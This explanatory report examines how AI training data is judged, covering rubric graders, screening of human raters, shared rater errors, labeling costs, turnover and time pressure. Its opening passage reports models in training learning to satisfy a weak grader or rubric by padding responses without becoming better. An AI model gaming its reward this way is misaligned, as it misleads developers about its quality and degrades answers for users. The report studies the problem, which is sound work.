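The grader's random mistakes could explain part of the rise, because they account for a larger share of newly credited criteria once a model stops improving. But they wouldn't explain why the weak grader's scores kept rising after the checkers' scores had leveled off. The model had apparently learned to write responses that the weak grader overrated.

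In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, a criterion had several requirements and the response met only some of them. In another 35%, the grader gave credit for something the response hadn't stated. Splitting criteria with several requirements into single checks, as described earlier, should reduce the first problem. The study doesn't show whether people would make the same mistakes as the graders.

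Even when the grader used in training was strong, capable models judged the trained model's responses to be better than those from before training if they used the rubric, and worse if they didn't. The trained model's responses had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Every criterion in these rubrics had a positive weight, so a response could easily gain points by adding material and would often lose none for false claims or padding.

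This is good evidence that models can learn to satisfy a rubric without becoming better overall. But all the judges in these comparisons were models, and people might have preferred the more complete answers. The rubrics also came from an existing collection, RubricHub, and the result might differ for rubrics that deduct points for faults, as HealthBench's do.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step, so that the model can't keep optimizing for the same rubric. This may make loopholes harder to exploit, but it can't add a criterion that the expert forgot to write.

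The overall human judgments suggested earlier as a safeguard for checklists could also help here. If raters who haven't seen the rubric prefer the responses the model gave before training, the expert should look for what got worse. She might find that answers about fever medicine now list a dozen rare side effects before the dose, and add a criterion that deducts points when the dose is hard to find.

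## Do qualification tests and ongoing checks produce accurate rater pools?

Human judgments can expose a flaw in a rubric only if the raters are accurate, so developers test applicants before hiring them and check their work afterward. These tests and checks are fairly good at removing careless raters but much worse at finding careful raters who have misunderstood the task, especially when most of their colleagues share the misunderstanding.

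### What each filter can detect

| Filter | How it works | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work history | Admits people whose past clients accepted nearly all their work | Workers with many rejections | Bad work that clients accepted without checking |
| Comprehension quiz | Asks questions about the guideline | People who haven't read or understood the rules | People who know the rules but apply them badly |
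| Sample task | Compares applicants' labels with reference labels | Misapplied rules | Mistakes on cases the sample lacks |
| Trial period | Gives new raters real work under close supervision | Fatigue, carelessness and slow work | Changes after the trial ends |
| Attention check | Includes a question that anyone reading carefully would get right | People who click without reading | Attentive people with the wrong standard |
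| Gold items | Hides items with known answers in ordinary work | A drop in a rater's accuracy | Mistakes on cases the gold items don't cover |
| Comparison with peers | Compares raters' labels on the same items | Raters who differ from the rest | Mistakes that most raters share |
| Expert spot check | Has an expert review some finished work | Errors on real items, including shared ones | Errors outside the sample, or that the expert also makes |

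Work history is the easiest of these filters to apply because crowdsourcing platforms already record it. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a review of how language researchers describe their labelers, reports that the typical requirement is a 95% acceptance rate in previous jobs. Much stricter requirements still let in many people who don't do the work properly. For *Quality Assured* (2024), Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues admitted only Mechanical Turk workers with a 98% acceptance rate and more than 5,000 completed tasks. About 20% of the images these workers labeled were spam, which the researchers define as deliberately poor work submitted for payment.

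Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023), in *A Needle in a Haystack*, required workers to have a 99% approval rate, but 62 of the 200 still failed an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the question and select particular answers. Excluding those 62 raised average agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.25 to 0.41. But paying attention did not ensure accuracy, since 112 of the 138 workers who passed the check made more than one mistake on the sample task.

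Gold items measure accuracy more directly, at least for tasks with strictly defined answers. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) warns that preparing them takes time, because they must be numerous and varied enough to represent the project's data.

Projects differ in how they respond to low scores on gold items. *EmoBench-UA* (2025), a dataset on emotions in Ukrainian text, temporarily banned raters whose accuracy on recent gold items fell below 40% and made them repeat their training. *MultiProSE* (2025), a dataset of Arabic news text labeled for propaganda, sentiment and emotion, discarded all labels from any rater whose reliability score was below 70%.

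A 40% threshold catches few raters except those who are guessing. With ten gold items, a rater who is right only 60% of the time would fall below it about 5% of the time. A 70% threshold can be unfair when there are few gold items. A rater who is right 75% of the time would score below 70% about 20% of the time with 20 gold items, but only about 1% of the time with 400, roughly the number in *MultiProSE*.

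Spot checks have the same problem with small samples. *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses human judgments of videos, inspected 20% of each batch and had a different rater redo the whole batch if more than 10% of the inspected labels were wrong. If a batch had 100 labels, the inspection would cover 20, and a rater who is wrong 15% of the time would pass about 40% of such inspections.

### The arithmetic of a ten-question test

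Suppose applicants must answer at least eight of ten questions correctly to pass. An applicant who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance of passing, and one who is right 70% of the time has a 38% chance.

If applicants are split evenly between the two kinds, the better raters make up 0.93 / (0.93 + 0.38), or 71%, of those who pass. The test raises the pool's average accuracy only from 80% to 84%.

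A longer test separates the two groups better:

| Pass mark | 90% raters who pass | 70% raters who pass | Better raters among those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 93% | 38% | 71% |
| 9 of 10 | 74% | 15% | 83% |
| 16 of 20 | 96% | 24% | 80% |
| 32 of 40 | 98% | 11% | 90% |

Raising the pass mark to nine out of ten also improves the pool, but it rejects a quarter of the better applicants, while the longer tests reject very few of them.

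The share of accurate raters among those who pass also depends on who applies. If only one applicant in five is right 90% of the time, those raters make up 38% of the people who pass the original test. A test that works well for a labeling company with experienced staff could therefore work badly on an open platform.

These calculations hold only if the test questions resemble the actual work. If the test contains only easy questions, both kinds of rater may get 95% right, and a longer test won't distinguish between them.

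A more demanding test may not help much. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) describes two entry tests tried before the main project. Only 40% of applicants passed the first version, and listeners in that trial recognized the emotion correctly 54.9% of the time. The second version added three questions that asked which of two recordings better expressed an emotion, but it also made the original questions easier. The paper concludes that stricter tests can improve data quality slightly, while overly complex ones may reduce the supply of raters without making their labels much more reliable. Because the second version was harder in one way and easier in another, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of strictness.

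### Twelve workers out of 200

Zhang, Mille and colleagues tested a much more selective process, designed to find Mechanical Turk workers who could judge summaries. It had two steps:

1. Workers studied definitions and examples of six qualities, such as good grammar and faithfulness to the article, and explained the instructions in their own words. They then judged whether each of three summaries had each quality. To continue, they had to pass the attention check and make no more than one mistake, as judged against the researchers' answers.
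2. The remaining workers scored 40 summaries from 1 to 10 for how well they captured the most important information. This took about an hour, and everyone who finished joined the final pool.

Of the 200 workers, 26 passed the first step and 12 finished the second. The first step was strict. If a worker's 18 answers were independent, someone who was right 90% of the time would have only a 45% chance of passing, and someone who was right 70% of the time would have about a 1% chance.

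The second step tested whether workers would finish a long task, but set no minimum standard of accuracy. One of the 12 workers submitted most of their work faster than people usually read the articles, and agreed poorly with the others.

The researchers then gave the pool a new task, which was to score how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another, from 1 to 5. Eight of the 12 completed it within a week. Other groups did the same task for comparison:

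| Raters | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| 276 workers who hadn't gone through the process | 0.08 |
| The most reliable 19% of those workers, according to a statistical filter | 0.38 |
| Eight workers from CloudResearch, a service that finds reliable crowd workers | 0.51 |
| Eight workers from the two-step process | 0.53 |

The process selected people who agreed with each other. On the earlier 40 summaries, agreement was also higher among the 12 workers than among three researchers who did the same task (0.40 versus 0.20).

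Their measured agreement with experts was much weaker. Zhang and colleagues compared the workers' median scores with experts' scores on 50 randomly chosen questions and reported a rank correlation of 0.03. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, which they acknowledged was too wide to support a conclusion.

The published correlation may also be wrong. Recalculating it from the scores for all 50 questions, which are in the paper's appendix, gives 0.33. The same calculation reproduces the published 0.83 for OpenAI's GPT-4, so the method of calculation doesn't seem to explain the difference.

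Even 0.33 is a weak match with the experts for workers who had made at most one mistake on the entry test. The experts also disagreed among themselves (their alpha was 0.52), which would limit how closely anyone could match them. Another likely reason is that the task changed. Workers answered yes-or-no questions about the quality of one summary on the entry test, but later had to compare the information in two. Practice on one kind of rating also did little to improve another in Pulakos's experiments.

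### When most raters share a mistake

Workers can agree on a wrong answer, as happened on several of the 50 questions. In one, they scored how much of the sentence "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight" also appeared in a summary about how rare it is for a chief executive not to speak to the press. The experts gave it the lowest score, 1, but the median score was 5 both for workers from the two-step process and for those from CloudResearch. Comparing workers with their peers on this question would have made anyone who gave the experts' score look unreliable.

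Zhang and colleagues call this question and two others controversial. Without those three questions, the correlation recalculated from the appendix rises from 0.33 to 0.52, so a few large shared errors account for much of the poor match.

Peer comparison can make a whole pool less accurate. Suppose seven of ten raters misread a rule that affects 30% of items, and nobody makes any other mistakes. The seven always match the majority, while the three who understand the rule match it on only 70% of items. If the developer removes everyone who matches the majority less than 80% of the time, the effect is:

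| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between two raters | 86% | 100% |
| Average accuracy | 79% | 70% |

Statistical filters that estimate reliability from the pattern of everyone's answers carry the same risk. They work well when most raters are right and errors are independent, but without outside evidence they can't detect when the majority has misread a rule.

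High agreement after screening is therefore weak evidence that the screening worked. (In the InstructGPT project, the unscreened raters agreed with each other more than the screened ones did.)

Comparing raters' labels with reference labels can reveal a shared mistake that comparing raters with each other would hide. For *FACET* (2023), an image dataset, raters had to draw boxes tightly around people, but many also included objects the person was holding, such as a guitar. The researchers noticed this during training by checking the boxes against reference boxes, and the raters' boxes were much better after they received individual feedback.

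However, the researchers rejected some raters without reviewing their boxes individually. The cutoff was an overlap of 0.85 with the reference box, calculated as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If including a guitar makes a box 30% larger than the reference, the overlap is at most 1 / 1.3, or 0.77. The cutoff could therefore have excluded raters who needed only one sentence of feedback.

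A developer can reduce this risk by checking why raters fail before removing them. If many otherwise accurate raters miss the same gold item, the problem may be the item's reference label or the guideline.

### Quality checks at labeling companies

Labeling companies often have experienced staff check each rater's work before delivering it. In *Quality Assured*, Rädsch and colleagues tested how much these checks improved the outlines of surgical instruments in the experiment on instructions described earlier. A software company gave the researchers copies of the outlines from before and after the checks. The labeling companies didn't know they were taking part in a study.

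The checks did not substantially improve outlines drawn with minimal instructions. With either of the more detailed sets of instructions, the median overlap with the reference outlines didn't change at two of the four companies and rose by less than 2% at the other two. The checkers removed a few severe errors, such as missed instruments, but most of these errors remained.

Better instructions made a much larger difference. Raters given instructions with pictures drew far better outlines than raters given poorer instructions, even after checkers had corrected the second group's work. Rädsch and colleagues therefore recommend improving the instructions before paying for more checks.

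The checks probably added so little partly because the checkers worked from the same instructions as the raters. If the instructions don't specify whether a needle counts as an instrument, the checker has to guess too. The researchers also declined to answer the companies' questions about the instructions, so that no company would have an advantage. In an ordinary project, a checker could ask the client about the needle and pass the answer to the team.

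The comparison also measures only the benefit of correcting finished work. The staff who make the corrections often train the raters too, and the raters knew someone would check their outlines. The training and the expectation of being checked could both have improved the outlines before the checks began. This may help explain why the labeling companies produced no spam, though they also employed their raters directly.

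The checks were more useful on some difficult images, such as those with dark or crossing instruments. Similarly, a developer of AI systems could ask experts to check long technical answers more often than simple ones. It is less clear whether the small overall benefit carries over to AI outputs, because a checker can easily approve a roughly correct outline, while someone who re-rates a chatbot's answer from scratch may notice an error the first rater missed.

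### MENLO: a current program

*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that combines many of these filters. Researchers at Meta wanted to know whether chatbot responses in 47 language varieties sounded as if a native speaker had written them. Raters scored responses from 1 to 5 on fluency, tone, fit with the local culture, and accuracy about local facts.

Most raters came from an outside company, which checked their identity and location and required a language certificate. They then went through these steps:

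1. They watched a video that explained the task, read supporting documents and took practice quizzes.
2. They took a qualification quiz with questions about the guideline and sample responses to rate.
3. They took practice tests for each of the four qualities, with reference labels from the researchers. The pass mark was 80%, and anyone who scored lower received more training.
4. During the main work, the researchers compared their ratings with those of expert raters and looked for systematic errors.

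The researchers also hired an expert rater for 43 of the languages, after a 30-minute language interview. The experts took the same practice tests, attended live training and had two or three question sessions a week, while the outside raters had one. Both groups could refer difficult cases to the researchers.

The practice tests used English examples, even for people who would rate other languages. This lets a project use one set of reference labels for every language, but a Swahili rater can pass without showing that she can recognize an awkward sentence in Swahili. The language certificate and the comparison with experts should partly make up for this.

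Retraining people instead of rejecting them makes sense if they failed because they misunderstood the guideline. But some will pass a short retest by luck. On the ten-question test above, a rater who stays at 70% accuracy has a 62% chance of passing at least once in two attempts. New questions and a longer second test would reduce this problem.

Whitehouse and colleagues report high agreement, with an average alpha of 0.84. Eighty percent of rating pairs differed by no more than one point, up from 75% in a pilot. The researchers had also changed the prompts, guidelines and rating software since the pilot, so the increase doesn't show whether the tests helped.

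The reported alpha of 0.84 is also hard to reconcile with 20% of pairs differing by at least two points. With that many large differences, the average squared difference within pairs is at least 0.8. The ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2, so two ratings chosen at random would have an average squared difference of about 2.9. The usual alpha for numerical scores is one minus the ratio of the first average to the second, so it could be no higher than about 0.72. Whitehouse and colleagues may have used a different version of alpha or a different set of ratings, but there is reason for some caution about the 0.84.

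### Raters who ask a language model

A rater can now paste an item into a chatbot and submit its answer. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, 44 said they had noticed answers written by a language model. These are the researchers' impressions, so they don't show how many workers use models. Some researchers may have missed model-written answers, and others may have mistaken fluent human writing for a model's.

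The most common signs of AI use were a typical AI writing style and unusually fast work, each mentioned by 28 of the 44. Among those who took precautions, 68% warned workers not to use models, 61% used attention checks, and fewer disabled copying and pasting. None of these measures is reliable. A model can follow the instruction in an attention check, and a worker can photograph the screen instead of copying the text. Nine of the survey's own respondents said they had used AI to fill in part of it.

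The survey covered written answers, but model use may be even harder to detect in ratings because a numerical score has no writing style. Fast submissions are still a clue, although a worker can wait before submitting.

Gold items may favor people who use a model. On the 50 summary questions described above, GPT-4's scores matched the experts' much better than the workers' did. A worker who pasted the questions into GPT-4 would probably have passed a check based on the experts' answers, while an honest worker might have failed.

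Raters who take their answers from the same model will repeat its mistakes, even if using it could seem to improve accuracy. If three of five raters submit the model's answers, the majority vote always follows the model, so the developer pays for five judgments and effectively gets one. If the developer wants people's own opinions, the model's answers are no use, even when they sound reasonable.

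Qualification tests can also fail because the answers leak. Suppose a test has ten questions and a pass mark of eight. An applicant who is right 70% of the time has a 38% chance of passing. If she has seen the answers to five of the questions, she needs only three of the other five, and her chance rises to 84%. Drawing each applicant's questions from a large, regularly updated pool would make leaks less useful.

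If workers share accounts, the person who passes the test may not be the one who does the work. Checking identity only at the start wouldn't catch this, but occasional checks during the work could help, even if the second person is just as accurate. If the second person is less accurate, gold items in the main work could also reveal the sharing. The studies above don't measure how common leaks or shared accounts are.

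### Whom does a filter exclude?

Filters can remove good raters for reasons unrelated to their judgment. Zhang and colleagues accepted only workers in the United States, and seven of the 26 people who passed their first step never started the second, perhaps because they were busy or had found better-paid work. *EmoBench-UA* required unpaid training, which probably discouraged some people who couldn't afford to work for free. It also permanently banned anyone who submitted three pages in a row in under 15 seconds each. That rule should mostly exclude careless raters, but it could also exclude a fast reader when the texts are very short.

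Whether these exclusions change the results depends on the task. If raters check whether a response gives the correct dose of a medicine, a pool of people with plenty of free time may do as well as any other. If the developer wants to know what the public finds offensive, the same pool could give a misleading answer.

A qualification test is especially risky when it treats opinions as right or wrong. Suppose 60% of a community finds a certain kind of joke offensive and 40% doesn't. If the test counts "offensive" as the correct answer and removes half the people who disagree, the remaining pool is split 75% to 25%, and the developer sees a much stronger consensus than exists in the community. Removing raters for inconsistency can also change results. In PluriHarms, it flipped many of the majority verdicts on harm.

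The best way to check whether a qualification test selects accurate raters is to have a random sample of people who failed it do some of the same work as those who passed. For factual questions, the developer can score both groups against reference labels that neither the raters nor the people who wrote the test produced. If the groups are equally accurate, the test is excluding people without improving accuracy. Opinion questions have no correct answers to score against, so a difference between the groups means that the test has changed whose opinions the developer collects.

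## What do these measures cost, and what limits their scale?

Only some of the costs of these measures grow with the size of the project. Writing and testing a guideline costs about the same whether raters label a thousand items or a million. Recruiting, testing and training cost a certain amount per rater, and the developer pays again whenever it replaces one. Reading time, checks and repeat labels cost money on every item.

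One formula combines these costs:

cost per correct label = [F/N + k × (c + h/L)] / A

F is the cost of the guideline, N is the number of items, and k is the number of labels per item. Each label costs c in reading time and checks. Preparing one rater costs h, and each rater produces L labels before leaving. A is the share of final labels that are correct.

If recruiting, testing and training a rater costs $150, that adds 15 cents to the cost of each label when the rater completes 1,000 labels, and $1.50 when the rater leaves after 100.

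### Three cheap labels or one better one

Suppose raters are right 70% of the time and each label costs $1. A developer could buy three labels per item and take the majority, which is right 78% of the time if the raters' errors are independent. Or she could spend $8,000 on a better guideline and training that raise a single rater's accuracy to 80%, and buy one label per item.

| Items | Three labels: total | Three labels: per correct label | Guideline and training: total | Guideline and training: per correct label |
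|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $3,000 | $3.83 | $9,000 | $11.25 |
| 4,000 | $12,000 | $3.83 | $12,000 | $3.75 |
| 10,000 | $30,000 | $3.83 | $18,000 | $2.25 |
| 100,000 | $300,000 | $3.83 | $108,000 | $1.35 |

The second plan saves $2 per item, so it becomes cheaper above 4,000 items. That threshold rises to about 4,300 if raters take 15% longer with the new guideline, as they did with the full rules on wheelchair access. It rises instead to 6,000 if half of the $8,000 went on training and the developer has to replace the whole team once.

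Paying raters a bonus for accuracy was poor value in the wheelchair experiment. The bonus could add two-thirds to a rater's pay, and raters who were offered it spent 27% longer on each image, but it raised accuracy by only about two percentage points. Laux and colleagues conclude that rules were the cheaper way to raise accuracy, leaving aside the one-time cost of writing them.

### When the errors are shared

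The case for three labels assumes that raters make errors independently. Suppose instead that they misread a rule that affects 30% of items, and are right 10% of the time on those items and 96% of the time on the rest. A single rater is still right on about 70% of items (70.2%), but the majority of three is right on only 70.5%.

On 10,000 items, the two extra labels per item cost $20,000 and add about 31 correct answers. If raters' errors were independent, they would add 840. Clarifying the rule would add about 2,580 correct answers if raters then did as well on the affected items as on the others.

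The developer can find out fairly cheaply which situation she is in. On yes-or-no questions, items on which all three raters agree would be right about 93% of the time in the first case and only 74% in the second. An expert who spent five minutes on each of 100 such items, at $111 an hour, would cost about $925. This is worth doing before buying more labels. (For a few important items, discussion may also be a better use of money than more votes.)

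### What developers pay for judgments

Specialists earn several times as much as general raters. Mercor, which recruits people to produce training data for AI developers, gives an average of $31 an hour for freelance AI trainers in the United States in early 2026 in its *Freelance AI Training Jobs Guide*. Its *AI Trainer Salary* puts expert work at $75 to $200. According to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, an article from the Swedish business news site Dagens PS, Mercor advertises $110 to $250 for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers, and says its average is $111.

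These figures come from a company that wants people to apply. At the lower end, Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* reports that US raters working on Google's AI through a contractor, GlobalLogic, earned $16 to $21 an hour. Dagens PS relays a report that a company promised Swedish-speaking labelers at least €26 an hour, while workers on LinkedIn described pay as low as €3.

Combining some of these rates with times from earlier experiments gives a rough cost per judgment:

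| Task | Time | Hourly pay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark errors in a translated passage and score it | 34 seconds | $31 | $0.29 |
| Choose between two legal documents | 1.9 minutes | $60–150 | $1.90–4.75 |
| Score one legal document with a detailed rubric | 4.7 minutes | $60–150 | $4.70–11.75 |

The $1 label in the example is therefore realistic for a general rater who needs about two minutes. For a specialist paid $111 an hour, $1 would buy only about half a minute of work.

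Developers pay more than raters receive. Sacra, a research firm for investors, estimates that contractors get 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue. If that share applied to every hour of work, a developer would pay about $159 to $185 for an hour that earns the specialist $111.

Total spending is very large. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, which would be about $1.5 billion a year. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), an article from a recruiting company, cites a *Time* investigation for the claim that each major AI lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on human-made training data. Both totals include people who write material as well as people who judge it, and neither separates out spending on guidelines or training.

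### What a rubric costs

Writing a rubric takes much longer than judging one response. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes a Mercor project in which hundreds of people wrote prompts, ideal responses and detailed lists of criteria. Each task took several hours, and other people then reviewed the work.

Suppose the writer needs three hours and the reviewer one, both at $111 an hour. Each rubric then costs $444, and rubrics for 5,000 prompts, one for each conversation in HealthBench, would cost about $2.2 million. But a grading model can apply each rubric to any number of responses. If an expert would need five minutes to judge one response, at a cost of $9.25, the rubric becomes cheaper than expert judgment after 48 responses to the same prompt, ignoring the cost of running the grading model. A model in training may produce far more than 48 responses to a prompt.

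For a small benchmark with a few responses per prompt, having experts judge the responses directly could be cheaper than writing rubrics. Some rubrics also require expensive research. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that at least 300 people earned $100 an hour for answering specialist questions, which took about two hours each. One question asked for a comparison of laboratory methods for studying gene regulation. At that rate, a reference answer alone would cost about $200.

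### Too few experts

More money doesn't immediately produce more experts. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says AI labs want three to four times as much expert work as the company can supply. He has a commercial reason to say so, but the high pay suggests the shortage is real. One doctor told a reporter that Mercor's hourly rate matched his medical pay, so a developer may have to outbid hospitals for his time.

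Selection is also strict. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), Mercor says it accepts 1–2% of applicants, a smaller share than the 6% who completed the two-step screening for summary raters. Contrary Research, another firm that studies companies for investors, reports that every candidate takes a 20-minute interview with an AI system. At a 2% acceptance rate, applicants spend about 17 hours in interviews for each person accepted. Automation makes the interviews cheap for Mercor, and applicants can reuse a passed assessment on other projects, which spreads the cost of testing across those projects.

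Raters also need more expertise as models improve. Dagens PS describes how the mathematician Bogdan Grechuk writes problems he is convinced no model will solve within two years, then sees the latest version of ChatGPT solve one in half an hour. Far fewer people can find a mistake in an answer to one of his problems than in an answer to a school exercise, and a developer can't quickly train more of them.

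### Guidelines that go out of date

In the example above, the guideline has to stay useful for 4,000 items to repay its $8,000 cost, which takes eight weeks at 500 items a week. If the developer changes her policy on medical advice after four weeks, or releases a model that makes different mistakes, she may never recover the full amount.

Upkeep also costs money, because someone has to revise the guideline, update the gold items, retrain the raters and relabel the affected items. Since the second plan saves $2 per item, every $1,000 of monthly upkeep uses up the savings on 500 items. A project that labels fewer than 500 items a month for each $1,000 of upkeep would do better to keep the old guideline, unless the outdated rule causes serious errors.

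Telling everyone about a rule change can be expensive. The Nation (2025) reports an estimate that Google relies on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contracting companies. If each of them spent ten minutes on a new rule, that would take 2,000 hours and cost $32,000 to $42,000 at GlobalLogic's rates, though most changes would concern only some of the workers. Delays can also create disagreement. If one contractor passes on the new rule a week late, its raters will disagree with those at other companies for reasons unrelated to the responses.

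### Guidelines too long to remember

Repairing a guideline usually makes it longer. At 250 words a minute, a rater needs 40 minutes to read 10,000 words once, and she won't remember every rule a month later. Looking rules up takes time she may not have. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* describes complicated instructions for rating Bard, the predecessor of Google's Gemini, and relays a report that workers sometimes had only three minutes per response. In three minutes, a rater can read about 750 words, including the prompt, the response and any rule she checks.

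A developer could divide the work by topic, so that raters who judge medical answers don't have to learn the finance rules. Each rater would have less to remember, but the developer would need a separate test and a separate pool of raters for each topic. Small topics might not provide enough work to keep their raters.

Software can also show only the relevant rules beside each item, much as the short wheelchair instructions stayed on the screen. But with a long guideline, the software has to select which rules apply, and if it leaves one out, every rater who sees the item will miss that rule.

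### Working in many languages

Covering more languages means paying to prepare more raters. Whitehouse and colleagues collected 81,014 judgments in 47 language varieties. Raters took a separate practice test for each of the four qualities they judged, but each averaged only 31 to 52 judgments per quality. If preparing for one quality took an hour at $31, it would add about 74 cents to the cost of each judgment, based on the overall average of 42 judgments per quality. A project in one language could spread the same preparation over thousands of judgments.

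Adapting prompts to a region's customs is harder than translating the words. One of the prompts asks how to politely request a second helping of food at a friend's family gathering. A translator can put that into Korean or Swahili, but someone from the region has to decide what would sound polite there. The researchers hired native speakers from each region to translate and adapt the prompts.

They first ran a pilot on how well responses fit the local culture, using five languages that they spoke themselves, and struggled to agree even with each other. The table shows how often two ratings of the same response differed by no more than one point, before and after they revised the prompts and guidelines:

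| Language | Pilot | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 75% | 84% |
| German | 74% | 92% |
| Hindi | 74% | 92% |
| Italian | 79% | 71% |
| Russian | 71% | 79% |

Average agreement rose from 75% to 84%, but agreement in Italian fell, which a developer who looked only at the average would miss. The drop may be due to chance, since the pilot used only 200 prompts across the five languages, or the new instructions may have worked less well in Italian.

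### Turnover

Much of the turnover among raters comes from how companies organize the work. Fortune (2026) reports that projects at Mercor last weeks or months. Some end much sooner. A writer whom 凤凰网 calls Katya joined the rubric-writing project described above, which Mercor paused after two days and canceled a few days later. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler says in Longreads that companies hired and fired her on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor told the magazine it tries to give workers as much notice as possible.

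Large projects can end suddenly too. Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* relays a report that a Mercor project for Meta had more than 5,000 workers at its peak. Workers expected it to run until the end of the year, but it ended early, and Mercor offered them a similar project at lower pay. A Mercor spokesperson called the information inaccurate without saying which details were wrong.

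Three hours of training takes up 19% of a rater's time if she works on a project for 16 hours, but only about 1% if she works full time for six weeks. Thorough training therefore looks like a bad investment on short projects. Short projects also leave little time for the feedback on practice items that made raters more accurate in the job-performance experiments. A developer with steady work could keep a smaller team for longer, though the team would label more slowly and might have nothing to do between projects.

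### Hurried and tired raters

Cutting the time raters have for each task seems likely to reduce accuracy. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) quotes a newspaper report about a GlobalLogic rater whose time per task was cut from 30 minutes to 15, for responses of about 500 words. Reading 500 words takes about two minutes, so the time left for checking facts fell from about 28 minutes to 13.

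Pay rules can add to the pressure. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews with data workers, reports that companies reduce pay for overtime, and Bianet describes projects that pay nothing for time over the limit. Suppose a rater earns $21 an hour but isn't paid for time beyond 15 minutes on an item. If she spends 25 minutes checking a difficult medical answer, she effectively earns $12.60 an hour, so she has the most reason to rush the items that need the most care.

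Rushed raters may also make the same mistakes as each other. Raters with no time to check a citation will probably trust the response that sounds more confident, and voting wouldn't remove an error they share. Tiredness could have a similar effect. After losing her first project, one rater, Katya, accepted an offer to evaluate chatbot conversations. She had to join a training call on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after signing the contract, and then worked until she had to sleep.

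These accounts are good evidence about how some raters work, but none of them measures accuracy, and people with complaints may be more willing to talk to reporters. Google told the *Guardian* that its raters' judgments help it measure how well its systems work but don't directly affect its models. Even if that's true, inaccurate ratings could lead Google to the wrong conclusion about which model is better.

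A developer could measure the effect of time limits by planting known errors in responses and randomly assigning raters 15 or 30 minutes per response. At $21 an hour, the extra time costs $5.25 per response. If it led raters to catch one more error in every 20 responses, each additional error would cost $105 to find, which would be worth paying to catch a dangerous dose but not a clumsy sentence.
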